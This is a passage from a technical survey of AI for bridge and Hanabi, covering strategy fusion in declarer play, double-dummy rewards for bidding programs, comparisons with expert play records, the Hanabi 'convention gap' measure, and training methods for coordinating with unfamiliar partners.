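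Ginsberg later changed GIB's declarer play to address strategy fusion. The new version looks for a set of sampled deals in which one plan always wins. It goes through the deals in order, adding each one if a single plan can win in it and in all the deals already chosen. It then moves the rejected deals towards the front and tries again, in case a different order produces a plan that wins in more deals. GIB kept the old method for defence.

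The new version beat the old one by about 0.1 International Match Points (IMPs) a deal. IMPs convert the difference between two tables' scores on the same deal to a scale that reduces the effect of very large differences. Ginsberg puts the difference between an average club player and an expert at about 1.5 IMPs a deal. He warns that the 0.1 figure is noisy, because most of the differences in score came from bidding and defence rather than from declarer's play. He gives a standard deviation of 5.5 IMPs for a single deal between evenly matched pairs. At that standard deviation, an advantage of 0.1 IMPs a deal would reach twice its standard error after about 12,000 deals.

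The improvement was much clearer on composed problems, where GIB solved 163 of the 180 Bridge Master deals, up from 100. The composers had designed many of those deals to require combining several chances, which is where strategy fusion causes errors. Such deals are less common in ordinary play.

### Judging a move over all the deals at once

Cazenave and Ventos's αμ search corrects both faults by evaluating each of declarer's moves jointly over all the sampled deals. It records every plan as a list with a 1 for each deal the plan wins and a 0 for each deal it loses. If West has the queen in the first of two deals and East has it in the second, finessing against West gives (1, 0) and finessing against East gives (0, 1). Delaying the guess keeps both lists available, but each averages only ½. Ginsberg's line D gives (1, 1), so the search no longer scores it the same as a postponed guess.

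At declarer's turns, the search keeps every list that no other list matches or beats in all the deals. These lists form a Pareto front. At the defenders' turns, it combines one list from each branch in every possible way and takes the lower number for each deal, because defenders who see every card will choose the branch that is worse for declarer. In the three-deal example, the first position has the lists (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1), and the second has (1, 0, 0). The combinations are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0), so playing for deal 1 is best.

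This takes much longer than ordinary sampling, so the search covers only a few of declarer's moves before using the solver. At a depth of one move, it is the same as perfect-information Monte Carlo search. Cazenave and Ventos compared depths on 500 deals that the ordinary method won between 30% and 70% of the time. With 20 sampled deals per decision, searching three moves ahead raised the success rate from 60.2% to 62.0%, or 9 more contracts. With 40 sampled deals, it rose from 62.4% to 63.2%, or 4 more contracts. The deeper search chose a different card in only about 2% of decisions when using 20 sampled deals.

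*Optimizing αμ* (Cazenave, Legras and Ventos, 2021) reports a larger test with different defenders. In each of 10,000 deals, declarer had to win all 13 tricks at no trumps. The test compared αμ with Yves Costel's WBridge5, which has won the World Computer-Bridge Championship six times. Both programs played the same deals as declarer, and the comparison counted the deals in which just one made the contract.

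| Defence against both programs | Deals that only one program made | Share of those made by αμ |
|---|---|---|
| Double-dummy solver that sees every card | 567 | 69.7% |
| Perfect-information Monte Carlo search | 812 | 56.7% |
| WBridge5 | 755 | 42.8% |

Over all 10,000 deals, αμ as declarer made about 223 more contracts than WBridge5 against the solver's perfect defence, but about 109 fewer against WBridge5's defence. The standard errors are about 2 percentage points, so this reversal is unlikely to be due to chance.

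αμ had an advantage in the first test because its search assumes defenders who see every card, and that was the defence it met. Against WBridge5's defence, the advantage may have gone the other way. After talking to Costel, Cazenave and colleagues suggest that WBridge5 as declarer partly uses itself as its model of the defence. The result therefore doesn't show which program would do better against people, who defend like neither. αμ did beat ordinary perfect-information Monte Carlo search against all three defences, so repairing the two faults helped even when the defenders were not ideal.

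### Bidding for a double-dummy score

Programs that learn to bid are usually trained under the same assumption. To save time, training skips the card play. When the auction ends, a double-dummy solver calculates how many tricks declarer would take in the final contract, and the program receives the resulting score as its reward. Kita, Koyamada and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple, Solid, and Reproducible Baseline for Bridge Bidding AI*, trained their program on 12.5 million deals solved in advance.

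In a contract of three no trumps, which needs nine tricks, the ninth may depend on guessing which opponent holds a queen. When neither side is subject to the higher bonuses and penalties, Cazenave and Ventos give the score as 400 points for nine tricks and −50 for eight. The solver sees every card, so the reward is always 400, while a declarer without clues guesses right half the time and averages 175. The reward therefore overrates the bid by 225 points, though the bid may still be right if stopping lower would earn even less. Such errors can partly cancel over many deals, and *Human-Agent Cooperation in Bridge Bidding* (Lockhart, Burch and colleagues, 2020) cites a statistical study that found expert results close to double-dummy results on average.

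The reward also does not penalise the program for revealing information to the defenders in training, because double-dummy defenders already know every card. In actual play, an auction that describes a hand in detail helps partner choose a contract, but it also helps the defenders. Ginsberg notes that human experts often avoid bids that would reveal too much.

The reward also does not account for the mistakes that real opponents make. Cazenave and Ventos describe a declarer who holds a king that the ace will always capture in double-dummy play. A search based on the solver may discard the king as worthless. At the table, declarer can lead a small card of that suit from dummy, and the king could win a trick if the defender with the ace does not play it.

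Partners pose a different problem, because in self-play they learn the meaning of each bid together. In *Learning to Communicate Implicitly by Actions*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2020) used a simplified auction without opposing bids and gave their program extra reward when a bid improved its partner's estimate of its hand. But the partner's way of interpreting bids came from the same training, and Tian and colleagues left the case of partners who reason differently to future work.

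Lockhart and colleagues, at DeepMind, tested how the choice of training partner matters. They first trained a network to imitate WBridge5 on a million deals, using Standard American Yellow Card, a simple bidding system popular with casual partnerships. The network predicted 93.9% of WBridge5's bids in new deals. They then developed two agents from it by repeated search and retraining. During search, they modelled the first agent's partner as the original imitation of WBridge5 and the second agent's partner as the agent itself, which allowed the second agent's bids to change meaning as long as both partners changed together.

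They then tested each agent in two ways. In the pair test, two copies of the agent played against two copies of WBridge5. In the partner test, a single agent replaced one WBridge5, and they measured how much better or worse the remaining WBridge5 did with its new partner. The results below are in IMPs a deal over 10,000 deals. The final agents used extra search during play.

| Agent | Two copies as a pair | Partnering WBridge5 |
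|---|---|---|
| Imitation of WBridge5 only | −0.11 | −0.12 |
| Trained to partner the imitation | +0.56 | +0.48 |
| Trained to partner itself | +0.85 | +0.12 |

The two trained agents rank in opposite order in the two columns. The agent trained with itself is 0.29 IMPs ahead of the other when it partners a copy of itself and 0.36 IMPs behind when it partners WBridge5. Both differences are about four times their standard errors. The columns measure different things, so only scores within the same column can be safely compared.

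Even so, the agent trained with itself was a slightly better partner for WBridge5 than another copy of WBridge5 was. Lockhart and colleagues credit the starting policy and the cautious updates, which kept the agent's bidding close to that policy. Both agents had the same deals and double-dummy scoring, so the reversal comes from the partner, not the solver.

They also tested the agent trained to partner the imitation with a human expert, one of the paper's own researchers. Over 32 deals, the expert did 0.97 IMPs a deal better with this agent than with WBridge5, but the standard error was 0.76, so the real difference could easily be zero. The expert found that the agent preferred simple, direct auctions that would still work if the partners interpreted bids slightly differently, and that little if any of its advantage came from the double-dummy scoring. The agent trained with itself didn't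 play with the expert, so the experiment doesn't show whether the reversal would also occur with a person.

### The opponents and partners in later tests

A bidding program can also exploit errors in its model of the opponents that real opponents don't make. When GIB searched for a bid, it used its database of bidding rules to predict how everyone else would continue. Ginsberg points out that if the database contained a foolish response to a rare bid of seven diamonds, GIB would make that bid often, because its search would predict a mistake that real opponents wouldn't make. Lockhart and colleagues had a similar problem. When their search used the imitation of WBridge5 as its model of the opponents, the resulting agents beat the imitation but not WBridge5 itself. They solved this by using the current version of the agent as the opponent instead.

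WBridge5 has long been the standard opponent in tests of bidding programs, and their scores against it have risen steadily. *Joint Policy Search for Multi-agent Collaboration with Imperfect Information* (2020) reports +0.63 IMPs a deal for two copies of one model. Kita and colleagues reached +1.24 over 1,000 deals, with a standard error of 0.19. Their program started by imitating bids in the Standard American system, and it couldn't beat WBridge5 without this imitation stage.

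Part of these margins may come from the test conditions. Players in real bridge must explain their bidding agreements to the opponents, but these experiments generally ignore that rule. Lockhart and colleagues warn that programs trained without human bids may gain points because WBridge5 misinterprets their unfamiliar conventions. They checked their own agents on the roughly 20% of deals in which one side never bid, so that neither program could exploit the other's bidding. Their best pair still gained 0.37 IMPs a deal on these deals. Kita and colleagues add that WBridge5 isn't designed for double-dummy scoring, while the programs that beat it were trained with that scoring.

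*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, published in September 2026, also uses WBridge5 as an opponent. Language models write and improve the playing algorithms, including rules for bidding and a search that looks ahead. With a moderate search budget, the version with search won 70.5% against the version without it, averaged over five development runs. In one of those runs, the bidding rules rewarded higher suit bids without limit, and the auctions ended in contracts for all 13 tricks that declarer couldn't make. Search still won 77.5% to 85% against the version without it in that run, but it lost some boards against WBridge5 by more than 5,000 points. Both players in each partnership used the same algorithm, so none of these games tested whether a different partner could understand the bids.

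## What records of human bridge and Hanabi games show

Researchers who score bids with a double-dummy solver often defend the shortcut by citing records of human play, in which experts win about as many tricks as the solver predicts. Lockhart and colleagues cite a study by Richard Pavlicek, whom they describe as a world-class player. He used the results of 72 championship team events from 1996 to 2014, including the world championships, leaving out the 196 deals on which all four players passed. For each of the remaining 79,942 contracts, he compared declarer's result with the double-dummy result.

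The experts made 64.36% of their contracts and averaged 9.28 tricks, while the solver made 62.03% and averaged 9.21. Results from OKBridge, an internet club, are similar. *One for the math nerds* (2011), a bridge forum discussion, quotes Peter Cheung's comparison, which covers 383,000 deals and more than 25 million plays. Declarers averaged 9.21 tricks, 0.1 more than the solver. Pavlicek concludes that actual play is "pretty close" to double-dummy play, and that analyses using it should generally be sound.

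### How the opening lead changes the sign

Experts do better than the solver's perfect play because its defenders are perfect too, which gives them a large advantage on the first card. A real defender chooses the opening lead before dummy's cards are face up, knowing only their own 13 cards and the auction, while the solver always finds the most damaging lead.

Pavlicek removed this advantage by starting the solver after the lead the defender actually made. He could do this only for the 77,406 contracts whose records included the lead. The solver made 67.79% of these and the experts 64.35%, reversing the earlier difference. Against perfect play, no lead can do better than the solver's own, so using the actual lead can only help the solver as declarer.

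The small overall difference is therefore the sum of two larger ones. Real leads raised declarer's double-dummy success by about 5.8 percentage points, from 62.03% to 67.79%. Errors after the lead then cost declarers about 3.4 points on balance. (The two comparisons cover slightly different sets of deals, so these subtractions are approximate.)

The percentages of contracts made are below. A small slam is a contract to win 12 tricks, and a grand slam is a contract to win all 13.

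| Contract | Solver from the first card | Experts | Solver after the real lead | Experts, deals with a recorded lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All contracts | 62.03 | 64.36 | 67.79 | 64.35 |
| One no trump | 60.51 | 67.72 | 68.74 | 67.92 |
| Two of a suit | 64.22 | 66.79 | 68.78 | 66.85 |
| Three no trumps | 65.56 | 69.84 | 73.28 | 69.76 |
| Four hearts | 69.23 | 68.75 | 74.24 | 68.81 |
| Small slams | 67.99 | 66.65 | 73.67 | 66.70 |
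| Grand slams | 70.31 | 64.28 | 72.14 | 64.84 |

In grand slams, the solver beat the experts by 6 points even with its own opening leads. Pavlicek attributes this to the lead mattering less as contracts get higher. The real lead gained declarer only about 1.8 points in grand slams, which fits his explanation. Small slams fit it less well, because the real lead gained 5.7 points there, close to the average for all contracts.

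The bigger change at high levels is in the play after the lead. Declarers lost 7.0 points to errors at that stage in small slams and 7.3 in grand slams, but only 0.8 in one-level contracts. A likely reason is that a declarer in a grand slam must win every trick, so one wrong guess defeats the contract. The defenders also hold few high cards and have fewer chances to make a serious mistake.

### A reversal between contracts

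In the solver's results, contracts for two of a suit succeed more often than one no trump (64.22% against 60.51%). When experts play the hands, one no trump succeeds slightly more often (67.72% against 66.79%). This 0.9-point difference is only slightly more than its standard error of about 0.8, so it could be due to chance. Chance is much less likely to explain why the solver's 3.7-point advantage for suit contracts is missing from the experts' results.

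The opening lead accounts for most of the difference. When the solver has to start from the real lead, the two kinds of contract are practically tied, at 68.74% and 68.78%. The real lead is worth about 8 points to declarer in one no trump and under 5 in two of a suit. A contributor to *One for the math nerds* suggests a reason. If one player bids one no trump and everyone else passes, for example, the defender on lead has learned very little from the auction and may well choose the wrong suit.

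The same thing happens with two of the most common contracts. The solver makes four hearts more often than three no trumps, by 3.7 points, while the experts make three no trumps more often, by 1.1 points. This reversal also depends on a doubtful result. Four hearts is the only common contract below slam level that the solver made more often than the experts, and Pavlicek thinks that is probably a fluke. Experts made four spades 1.5 points more often than the solver. With the same advantage in four hearts, they would have made it more often than three no trumps, as the solver did.

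The two rows of each pair cover different deals, and the players chose the contracts. Players tend to stop in one no trump with evenly divided suits and in two spades with a long spade suit. A partnership therefore can't use the percentages to choose between the two contracts with a given pair of hands. A direct test would need players of equal skill to play both contracts on the same deals. The score also depends on more than the success rate, since contracts differ in how many points they earn when they succeed and lose when they fail.

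*How about using single dummy data?* lists further problems with learning from results at the table. Beginners and experts take different numbers of tricks with the same cards, and different auctions give the defenders different information. The contract also affects the play. A declarer in three spades may give up a chance of a tenth trick to make sure of the ninth, whereas a declarer in four spades has to try for the tenth. So the recorded results in three spades can underestimate how many tricks the same cards would take in four. Even large archives contain too few deals of rare situations for reliable averages.

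### Close averages and single decisions

Rong, Qin and An (2019), in *Competitive Bridge Bidding with Deep Neural Networks*, compared a double-dummy solver's trick counts with the real ones, deal by deal, in about a million expert games. The counts matched in 55.19% of the games and were within one trick of each other in more than 90%. They took this as evidence that double-dummy results are a very good approximation to expert play, and used those results as the reward for training their bidding program. But the counts differed in nearly 45% of the games, and a single trick can decide whether a contract succeeds.

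When Cheung's averages came up in the forum discussion, one participant objected that close averages show only that errors in opposite directions balance out. If a solver's estimates are one trick too high on half the deals and one too low on the other half, its average error is zero even though every estimate is wrong.

Even if the solver's average error over all deals is near zero, it may be unreliable for choosing between two bids, because it may overrate one more than the other, for example if only one depends on a guess.

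Another participant in the discussion gives an example with a slam. It succeeds if a suit does not divide 4–0, which is true 90% of the time, and if declarer also guesses which opponent has a queen. The slam makes 45% of the time at the table and 90% of the time double-dummy. Suppose a pair compares its score with the solver's result on each deal. By the participant's calculation, the pair loses 8.8 IMPs on average by staying out of the slam and 7.4 by bidding it. (The two figures treat the 4–0 division differently, but treating it the same way in both makes bidding look even better.)

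The order is different against real opponents who stop in game, the level below slam. In a heart or spade contract without the higher bonuses and penalties, bidding the slam gains 11 IMPs if it makes and loses 11 if it fails. The average is

$$0.45 \times 11 - 0.55 \times 11 = -1.1$$

IMPs, so the pair should stay out. A reply in the discussion points out that the solver can also underestimate declarer's chances, because its defenders always find a killing lead if there is one.

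*Construction and Elicitation of a Black Box Model* (2020) cites Pavlicek's study to support a use of this more demanding kind. The paper concerns a player who must either pass, leaving the opponents to play four spades doubled, or bid on. It labels each of 1,000 hands by solving 1,000 possible deals and comparing the scores. Pavlicek's averages suggest two small errors that both bias these labels towards passing. Experts made four spades about 1.5 percentage points more often than the solver, so the solver overrates passing. They also made five-level contracts about 1.6 percentage points more often, so the solver underrates bidding on. However, Pavlicek's figures do not separate doubled contracts, and the hands in the paper may differ from his.

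Double-dummy results can also mislead about which information matters. Rong and colleagues found that redealing the opponents' cards changed the solver's trick counts much less than redealing partner's cards did, and concluded that a bidding program doesn't need to estimate the opponents' cards. But the solver sees every hand, so it finesses the right way whichever opponent holds a missing queen, and moving the queen from one opponent to the other may not change its result. A real declarer could guess wrong and lose a trick. The test therefore leaves out part of the reason the opponents' cards matter.

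Counting errors card by card has a related weakness, because it treats a sensible play as a mistake if the cards happen to lie badly. Ginsberg used this method on championship records to measure how often human declarers turned a contract that was makeable double-dummy into one that was not. These errors became rarer as play went on, and GIB showed a similar pattern in games against itself. Ginsberg adds that human declarers often set problems for defenders who can't see every card, and that the method gives them no credit for this.

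Players make the same error when they check their results against the double-dummy analysis printed on hand records after a game and assume that missing a makeable contract was a mistake. The American Contract Bridge League (ACBL) warns against this. In its example, the analysis correctly lists seven clubs as makeable, but no sensible pair would bid it, because the partnership has only seven clubs and one opponent has the other six.

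### Measuring what hints convey in Hanabi

The benchmark in these bridge comparisons uses more information than any player has, but the one in *The Convention Gap*, a study of Hanabi (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026), uses less than a good player does because it takes every hint literally. The study calculates how often the cards that players chose should have failed if hints meant only what they literally state, then subtracts how often those cards actually failed.

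For play number $i$, let $\hat p_i$ be the literal probability of failure, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the play failed and 0 if it succeeded. Over $N$ plays,

$$\text{convention gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat p_i \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i$$

A gap of +20 percentage points means that plays failed 20 points less often than the literal content of the hints predicted.

In their worked example, hints have told a player that a card is red or blue and that its number is 2, 3, 4 or 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack has reached 3, so only the red 2 and the blue 4 would fit. The player counts the copies of each possible card that are not already visible in the partner's hand, the discard pile or the stacks:

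| | Red 2 | Red 3 | Red 4 | Red 5 | Blue 2 | Blue 3 | Blue 4 | Blue 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen copies | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Would fit now | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes | no |

Eight copies remain and three fit, so the card fails with probability 5/8. The player's other cards carry no hints here. If they did, the calculation would cover every way to deal the whole hand from the unseen cards while matching all the hints. For example, if hints show that another card must be the last unseen red 2, the card in question can't be a red 2.

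If the partner tends to hint at cards that are ready to play, as good players do, the hinted cards will succeed more often than 3 times in 8, and the gap will be positive.

Fukushima and colleagues prove that, over a large number of games, the gap tends to zero if three conditions hold:

1. The deck is fairly shuffled.
2. The partner's choices depend on the hidden cards only through what the game reveals in response, such as which cards a hint points out.
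3. The player uses only the record of the game, with no outside information.

The proof uses Bayes' rule. Let $h$ be everything the player has seen so far and $z$ a possible order of the deck that fits it. Then

$$P(z \mid h) \;\propto\; P(z)\; P(\text{partner's choices} \mid z)\; P(\text{player's choices} \mid z)$$

where the probability of each choice takes the earlier play into account. A fair shuffle makes the first factor equal for every $z$. The second and third conditions do the same for the other two factors, because each choice would have been just as likely with any deck that fits the record. All the possible decks are therefore still equally likely, and simply counting them gives the true probability of failure. Over many games, failures then match the predictions.

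This result doesn't depend on how well the player chooses cards. A cautious player fails less often, but the literal predictions of failure for that player's cards are also lower. So a gap that persists over many games shows that at least one condition is false. If the shuffle was fair and the player had no outside information, the partner's choices must have conveyed something beyond their literal content. As a check, Fukushima and colleagues simulated about 2.06 million plays with partners built to meet the second condition, and the gap was −0.01 points.

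### Human pairs, artificial partners and the gap

Fukushima and colleagues analysed 9,017 plays by human pairs from 425 games on hanab.live, which also supplied the games used to train Dizdarević and colleagues' human proxies. Based on literal content, 31.4% of these plays were expected to fail, but only 5.3% did, a gap of +26.2 points. Fukushima and colleagues also analysed 15,472 plays by people with AI partners, taken from a 2017 study by Eger and colleagues. The expected failure rate was 39.1% and the actual rate was 22.7%, a gap of +16.4 points.

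They also simulated 4,900 games among seven rule-based programs and found a gap of −0.6 points. The gap was close to zero mostly because the programs played cautiously. In almost 82% of their plays, the literal evidence guaranteed success, so the predicted and actual failure rates were both zero. Four of the seven programs made only plays of this kind. Two others had gaps close to zero on their uncertain plays, even though their partners did hint at playable cards. The seventh, a deliberately weak program called Flawed, failed more often than predicted, which pulled the average below zero.

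In human pairs, most of the gap came from cards that only one hint had pointed out. These made up 65% of plays and failed 5.5% of the time, against a literal prediction of 41.1%. When people played cards that no hint had pointed out, the cards failed much less often than predicted with human partners (22.3% against 68.5%). With AI partners, they failed more often than predicted (84.3% against 72.2%), possibly because a partner who points out playable cards usually has a good reason not to point out the others.

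The size of the gap depended on which of three AI partners a person had. Outer gave hints that added information. Intentional chose each hint to prompt a particular action from the person. Full did the same, and also interpreted the person's hints as signals to play or discard. The cards people played had similar literal risk with all three partners but failed at very different rates. The figures below are for cards held by human players. The last column gives the failure rate of the card that looked safest on literal evidence.

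| Partner | Predicted failure (%) | Actual failure (%) | Gap (points) | Failure of the safest-looking card (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 31.4 | 5.3 | +26.2 | 15.6 |
| Full | 38.5 | 14.4 | +24.1 | 22.5 |
| Intentional | 37.9 | 17.6 | +20.2 | 23.0 |
| Outer | 40.6 | 34.4 | +6.2 | 35.8 |

The difference also appears within individual participants. Twenty-two people played at least three games with both Full and Outer, and all of them had a larger gap with Full. Of the 21 who played that often with both Intentional and Outer, 20 had a larger gap with Intentional.

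Taken literally, Outer's hints ruled out an average of 39.0% of the remaining possibilities for a person's whole hand, against about 36% for the other two programs. For the cards that a hint pointed out, however, Outer ruled out a smaller share of possibilities than the others did. Those cards were also playable less often. When a person played a card straight after a hint, the play failed 30.8% of the time with Outer, 7.6% with Full and 8.3% with Intentional. Ranking the programs by possibilities eliminated across the whole hand would put Outer first, although people made the most failed plays with it.

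### Cards that looked riskier but failed less often

The last column of the table shows a ranking reversal on identical turns, a comparison the bridge records could not provide. For each turn when someone in a human pair played a card, Fukushima and colleagues also found the card in that hand with the lowest literal risk. These lowest-risk cards had an average predicted failure rate of 27.1%, against 31.4% for the cards people played. But the played cards failed 5.3% of the time, and the lowest-risk cards would have failed 15.6% of the time. An evaluation based on literal evidence alone would have marked many good choices as errors.

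The advantage was smaller with AI partners. It was about 8 points with Full and 5 with Intentional, and the 1.4-point advantage with Outer could be chance. So reading more into a hint helped when the partner had chosen it with the person's next action in mind.

The odds that a person would play a card fell by about 23% for each turn since its last hint, in a statistical model that also included literal risk, the number of hints and the card's position. But people weren't simply playing whichever card their partner had hinted at last. In human pairs, that rule would have failed 26.7% of the time, with the newest card chosen when a hint pointed out several.

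These comparisons change a single play and keep the rest of the game fixed. They assume the person would play some card on that turn, but a player who read hints literally might have discarded or given a hint instead. A literal player would also have reached different positions earlier in the game. The 10-point difference therefore applies to the recorded turns and is not an estimate of how much better one complete strategy would score than another.

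### Larger gaps, better play and their causes

A large gap does not indicate skill. Full had a gap of +16.9 points on its own plays, but 15.4% of those plays failed. Intentional and Outer almost never played a card unless they were certain, so they had gaps of zero and hardly ever failed. People also had a larger gap with Full than with Intentional. But under the official rule that three failed plays reduce the score to zero, their average score was highest with Intentional, at 12.1 points, compared with 2.9 with Outer.

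That rule also affects how the settings compare. Games between people and AI partners averaged 7.2 points, compared with 10.7 for games between programs. If every successfully played card counts, even after a third failure, the averages are 12.1 and 11.7 respectively, and the difference could be due to chance. A third failure ended 57.4% of the games between people and AI partners but only 26.0% of those between programs.

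The gap also can't show that a player understood a partner's intentions. One simulated program, which just played the card that a hint had pointed out, had a gap of +15.5 points with a partner that hinted at playable cards. A large gap isn't unique to people either, since agents trained by a method called Off-Belief Learning also produce one.

Selection affects all these figures. Hanab.live has an active community with a published system of conventions, so its players probably use conventions more than casual players do. The researchers could replay 1,055 completed games. They removed 457 in which known bots had made plays, and further checks for suspicious accounts left 425. They also excluded unfinished games, although the gap in those was similar, at +28.5 points. In the data on people with AI partners, two of the 228 participants made 53% of the human plays. When every participant counts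 equally, the gap falls from +16.4 to +14.6 points.

The proof's conditions may not hold perfectly either. Human pairs could have exchanged information through chat or the time they took to give a hint, and neither appears in the game record. Some games with AI partners used one of five preset decks, so the shuffle was not random. The differences between AI partners remained when Fukushima and colleagues excluded those games.

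Comparisons between human pairs and people with AI partners are the hardest to interpret, because the games came from different sites, with different players and interfaces. The comparison among the three AI partners is stronger, because Eger and colleagues assigned a partner at random for each game. But people chose which cards to play, and may have chosen differently with each partner. After adjustment for literal risk, the number of hints and the stage of the game, the gap was about 17 points larger with Full or Intentional than with Outer.

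This makes it likely that the partner's way of giving hints affected people's performance, but it doesn't establish how. People may have interpreted hints as instructions, or learned during play which cards tended to succeed with that partner. The partner may also have suited a person's existing fixed habit. Fukushima and colleagues suggest that swapping partners in experiments could separate these explanations.

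## Training methods meant for unfamiliar partners

Self-play maximises $J(\pi^1,\pi^2)$ by choosing both policies, so the agent trains only with a partner whose conventions it helped to form. Methods for unfamiliar partners don't assume that the agent will later play with such a partner, but they make another assumption instead. They may train the agent with a different partner, restrict what it can infer from the partner's moves, or vary the task so much that private conventions no longer help. The new assumption can also be wrong, and it is usually easy to find a partner for which it is.

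### A partner cloned from recordings

With enough recorded games, researchers can clone a human model $\hat\pi_H$ and train the agent as a best response to it:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi,\hat\pi_H)$$

Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) explain in *Optimal Behavior Prior* that a partner with a fixed policy can be treated as part of the environment, like a wall or a cooking time, so ordinary trial-and-error learning for a single agent is enough.

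The method assumes that real partners act like the model, but the model is only reliable in situations that came up in the recordings. During training, the agent also explores other situations and is rewarded for whatever works with the model there, including exploiting its errors. For example, the model might step aside whenever both cooks reach for the same dish, because no recording contained such a moment. The agent will then learn to rush for the dish, and it will collide with a person who does the same.

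Cloning normally starts from a network that acts almost at random, so much of the human data goes into teaching it the task. Yang and colleagues start from a network that has already learned to cook by self-play in many kitchens, then adjust it to match the human data. Dizdarević and colleagues used the opposite order for their Hanabi proxies. Yang and colleagues assume only that people act closer to optimally than to randomly. In their tests with simulated people, agents trained with ordinary clones did worse than self-play agents, while agents trained with the improved clones did best. Because the simulated people were models, these results are weaker evidence than tests with real people would be.

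### Fictitious Co-Play

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, replaced the human model with a crowd of artificial partners. They trained 32 self-play agents separately and saved a copy of each at three stages: before any training, when it reached half its final score, and at the end. They then trained a new agent as a best response to all 96 copies. If $\pi_{i,k}$ is agent $i$ at stage $k$, the objective is

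$$\max_{\pi}\; \frac{1}{96}\sum_{i=1}^{32}\sum_{k=1}^{3} J(\pi,\pi_{i,k})$$

The new agent trains with copies that no longer learn, so it has to adapt to their habits and can't teach them its own. When a population learns together, its members tend to end up playing the same way.

This approach assumes that people differ from one another in much the same ways as the copies do. Separate training runs are meant to supply different conventions, and the early copies are meant to represent less skilled partners. When the agent was paired with a model trained to imitate human play, the team delivered 10.6 soups per game if the agent had trained with copies from all three stages, but 4.7 if it had trained only with finished copies. With untrained partners, the figures were 8.6 and 1.0. Varying the design of the partners' networks raised the score with the human-imitating model from 4.7 to 7.0, but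 did not help when the early copies were already in the pool.

Biswas, Guan and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Pitfalls of Learning to Cooperate with Self Play Agents*, compared self-play agents with people in Overcooked. They found that the agents learn in a different pattern from people, and that a partly trained agent behaves very differently from a person with little skill. Agents taken from different stages of training therefore do not represent people of different skill levels.

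This finding weakens the usual explanation of why Fictitious Co-Play works more than it weakens the case for using it. Training with the early copies more than doubled deliveries with a proxy that had learned from people, so the agent learned something useful from them. It may have learned to keep working when its partner does little or gets in the way, and it could learn this from partners that don't resemble human beginners. But training with the pool doesn't ensure that the agent will work well with real beginners. A person who carries an onion to the wrong pot is pursuing a goal but making a mistake, and the agent may never have met that kind of mistake in training. Adding more stages of self-play training wouldn't necessarily fix this.

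The number of possible conventions is a further problem. In Overcooked, 32 runs may cover most of the sensible ways to share a kitchen, but Hanabi allows far more conventions. Hu and colleagues tried training a population of Hanabi agents before they settled on Other-Play, but the agents did not reach high cross-play scores.

### Other-Play

Other-Play uses the symmetries of the game, which are ways of relabelling it that change nothing important. If every red card in Hanabi became blue and every blue card red, the game would be exactly as hard as before. The five colours can trade places in 120 ways. Let $\Phi$ be the set of these relabellings, and let $\phi(\pi^2)$ be the partner's policy after relabelling $\phi$. The agent trains for its average score over all of them:

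$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\; J\big(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2)\big)$$

Other-Play gives each player its own random relabelling at the start of every training game. One self-play agent used a hint about a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", while another agent trained the same way took it to mean "play your second card". Agents can't develop such codes under Other-Play, because the colour that carries the message changes from game to game. In the lever game, averaging over relabellings makes the nine equal levers a poor choice.

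The partner in this objective is equivalent to the agent but may have made every arbitrary choice differently, much like an agent from a separate run of the same method. Twelve agents trained by an ordinary self-play method averaged 2.52 points in cross-play, and adding Other-Play raised this to 15.32. Adding Other-Play to a stronger version of the self-play method, which also trained the agents to predict whether a card was playable, raised the cross-play average from 17.65 to 22.07.

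Some arbitrary conventions don't depend on labels, however. One agent trained with Other-Play used a hint about any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Swapping the colours doesn't change this rule, so the training never penalised it. A partner with a different rule would still misread the hint.

*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* gives a cleaner example with two levers and two rounds. The players lose a point each round they choose different levers, and each sees the other's choice after the first round. In the first round they can only choose at random. If they match, they can both repeat their choice in the second round or both switch. Either rule guarantees another match, and relabelling the levers changes neither rule, so both are optimal under Other-Play. But if one player repeats and the other switches, they are certain to choose different levers.

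Other-Play also needs someone to supply a list of symmetries. This is easy for card colours, but Hu and colleagues describe finding symmetries automatically as a separate problem. Because the method treats equivalent labels as interchangeable, it ignores cues in the labels that people might use, such as the usual meaning of a red light.

### Off-Belief Learning

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, avoid the list of symmetries by controlling how an agent interprets its partner's past moves. The method keeps two assumptions apart that self-play combines. To estimate the hidden cards, the agent treats every past move as if a fixed policy $\pi_0$ had chosen it. To plan ahead, it assumes that everyone will follow the new policy $\pi_1$ from now on. If $\tau$ is everything the player has seen and $B_{\pi_0}(\tau)$ is the resulting estimate of the hidden state $z$, the value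 of action $a$ is

$$Q^{\pi_0\to\pi_1}(a\mid\tau)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim B_{\pi_0}(\tau)}\big[\text{score from playing } a \text{ in } z \text{ and then following } \pi_1\big]$$

and $\pi_1$ favours the actions with the highest values.

The simplest choice for $\pi_0$ is a policy that acts at random. A hint that a card is green then means only that the card is green, because a random player would have been equally likely to give that hint regardless of the rest of the hand. The agent can still give useful hints, since it expects its partner to act sensibly on their literal content.

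The game with the cat and the dog shows why the two assumptions need to differ. If Bob treats the light as random, guessing is worth $(10-10)/2=0$ to him, so he quits for 0.5. Alice can work this out. The light is worth 0.5 to her, quitting at once is worth 1, and removing the wall is worth $10-5=5$, so she removes the wall. If she also expected Bob's future moves to be random, removing the wall would be worth only

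$$-5+\frac{10-10+0.5}{3}\approx -4.8$$

and she would quit. Agents trained on that stricter assumption, which comes from a theory of human reasoning known as cognitive hierarchies, did quit when Hu and colleagues tested them. The Off-Belief Learning agents removed the wall and scored 5 with themselves and with each other.

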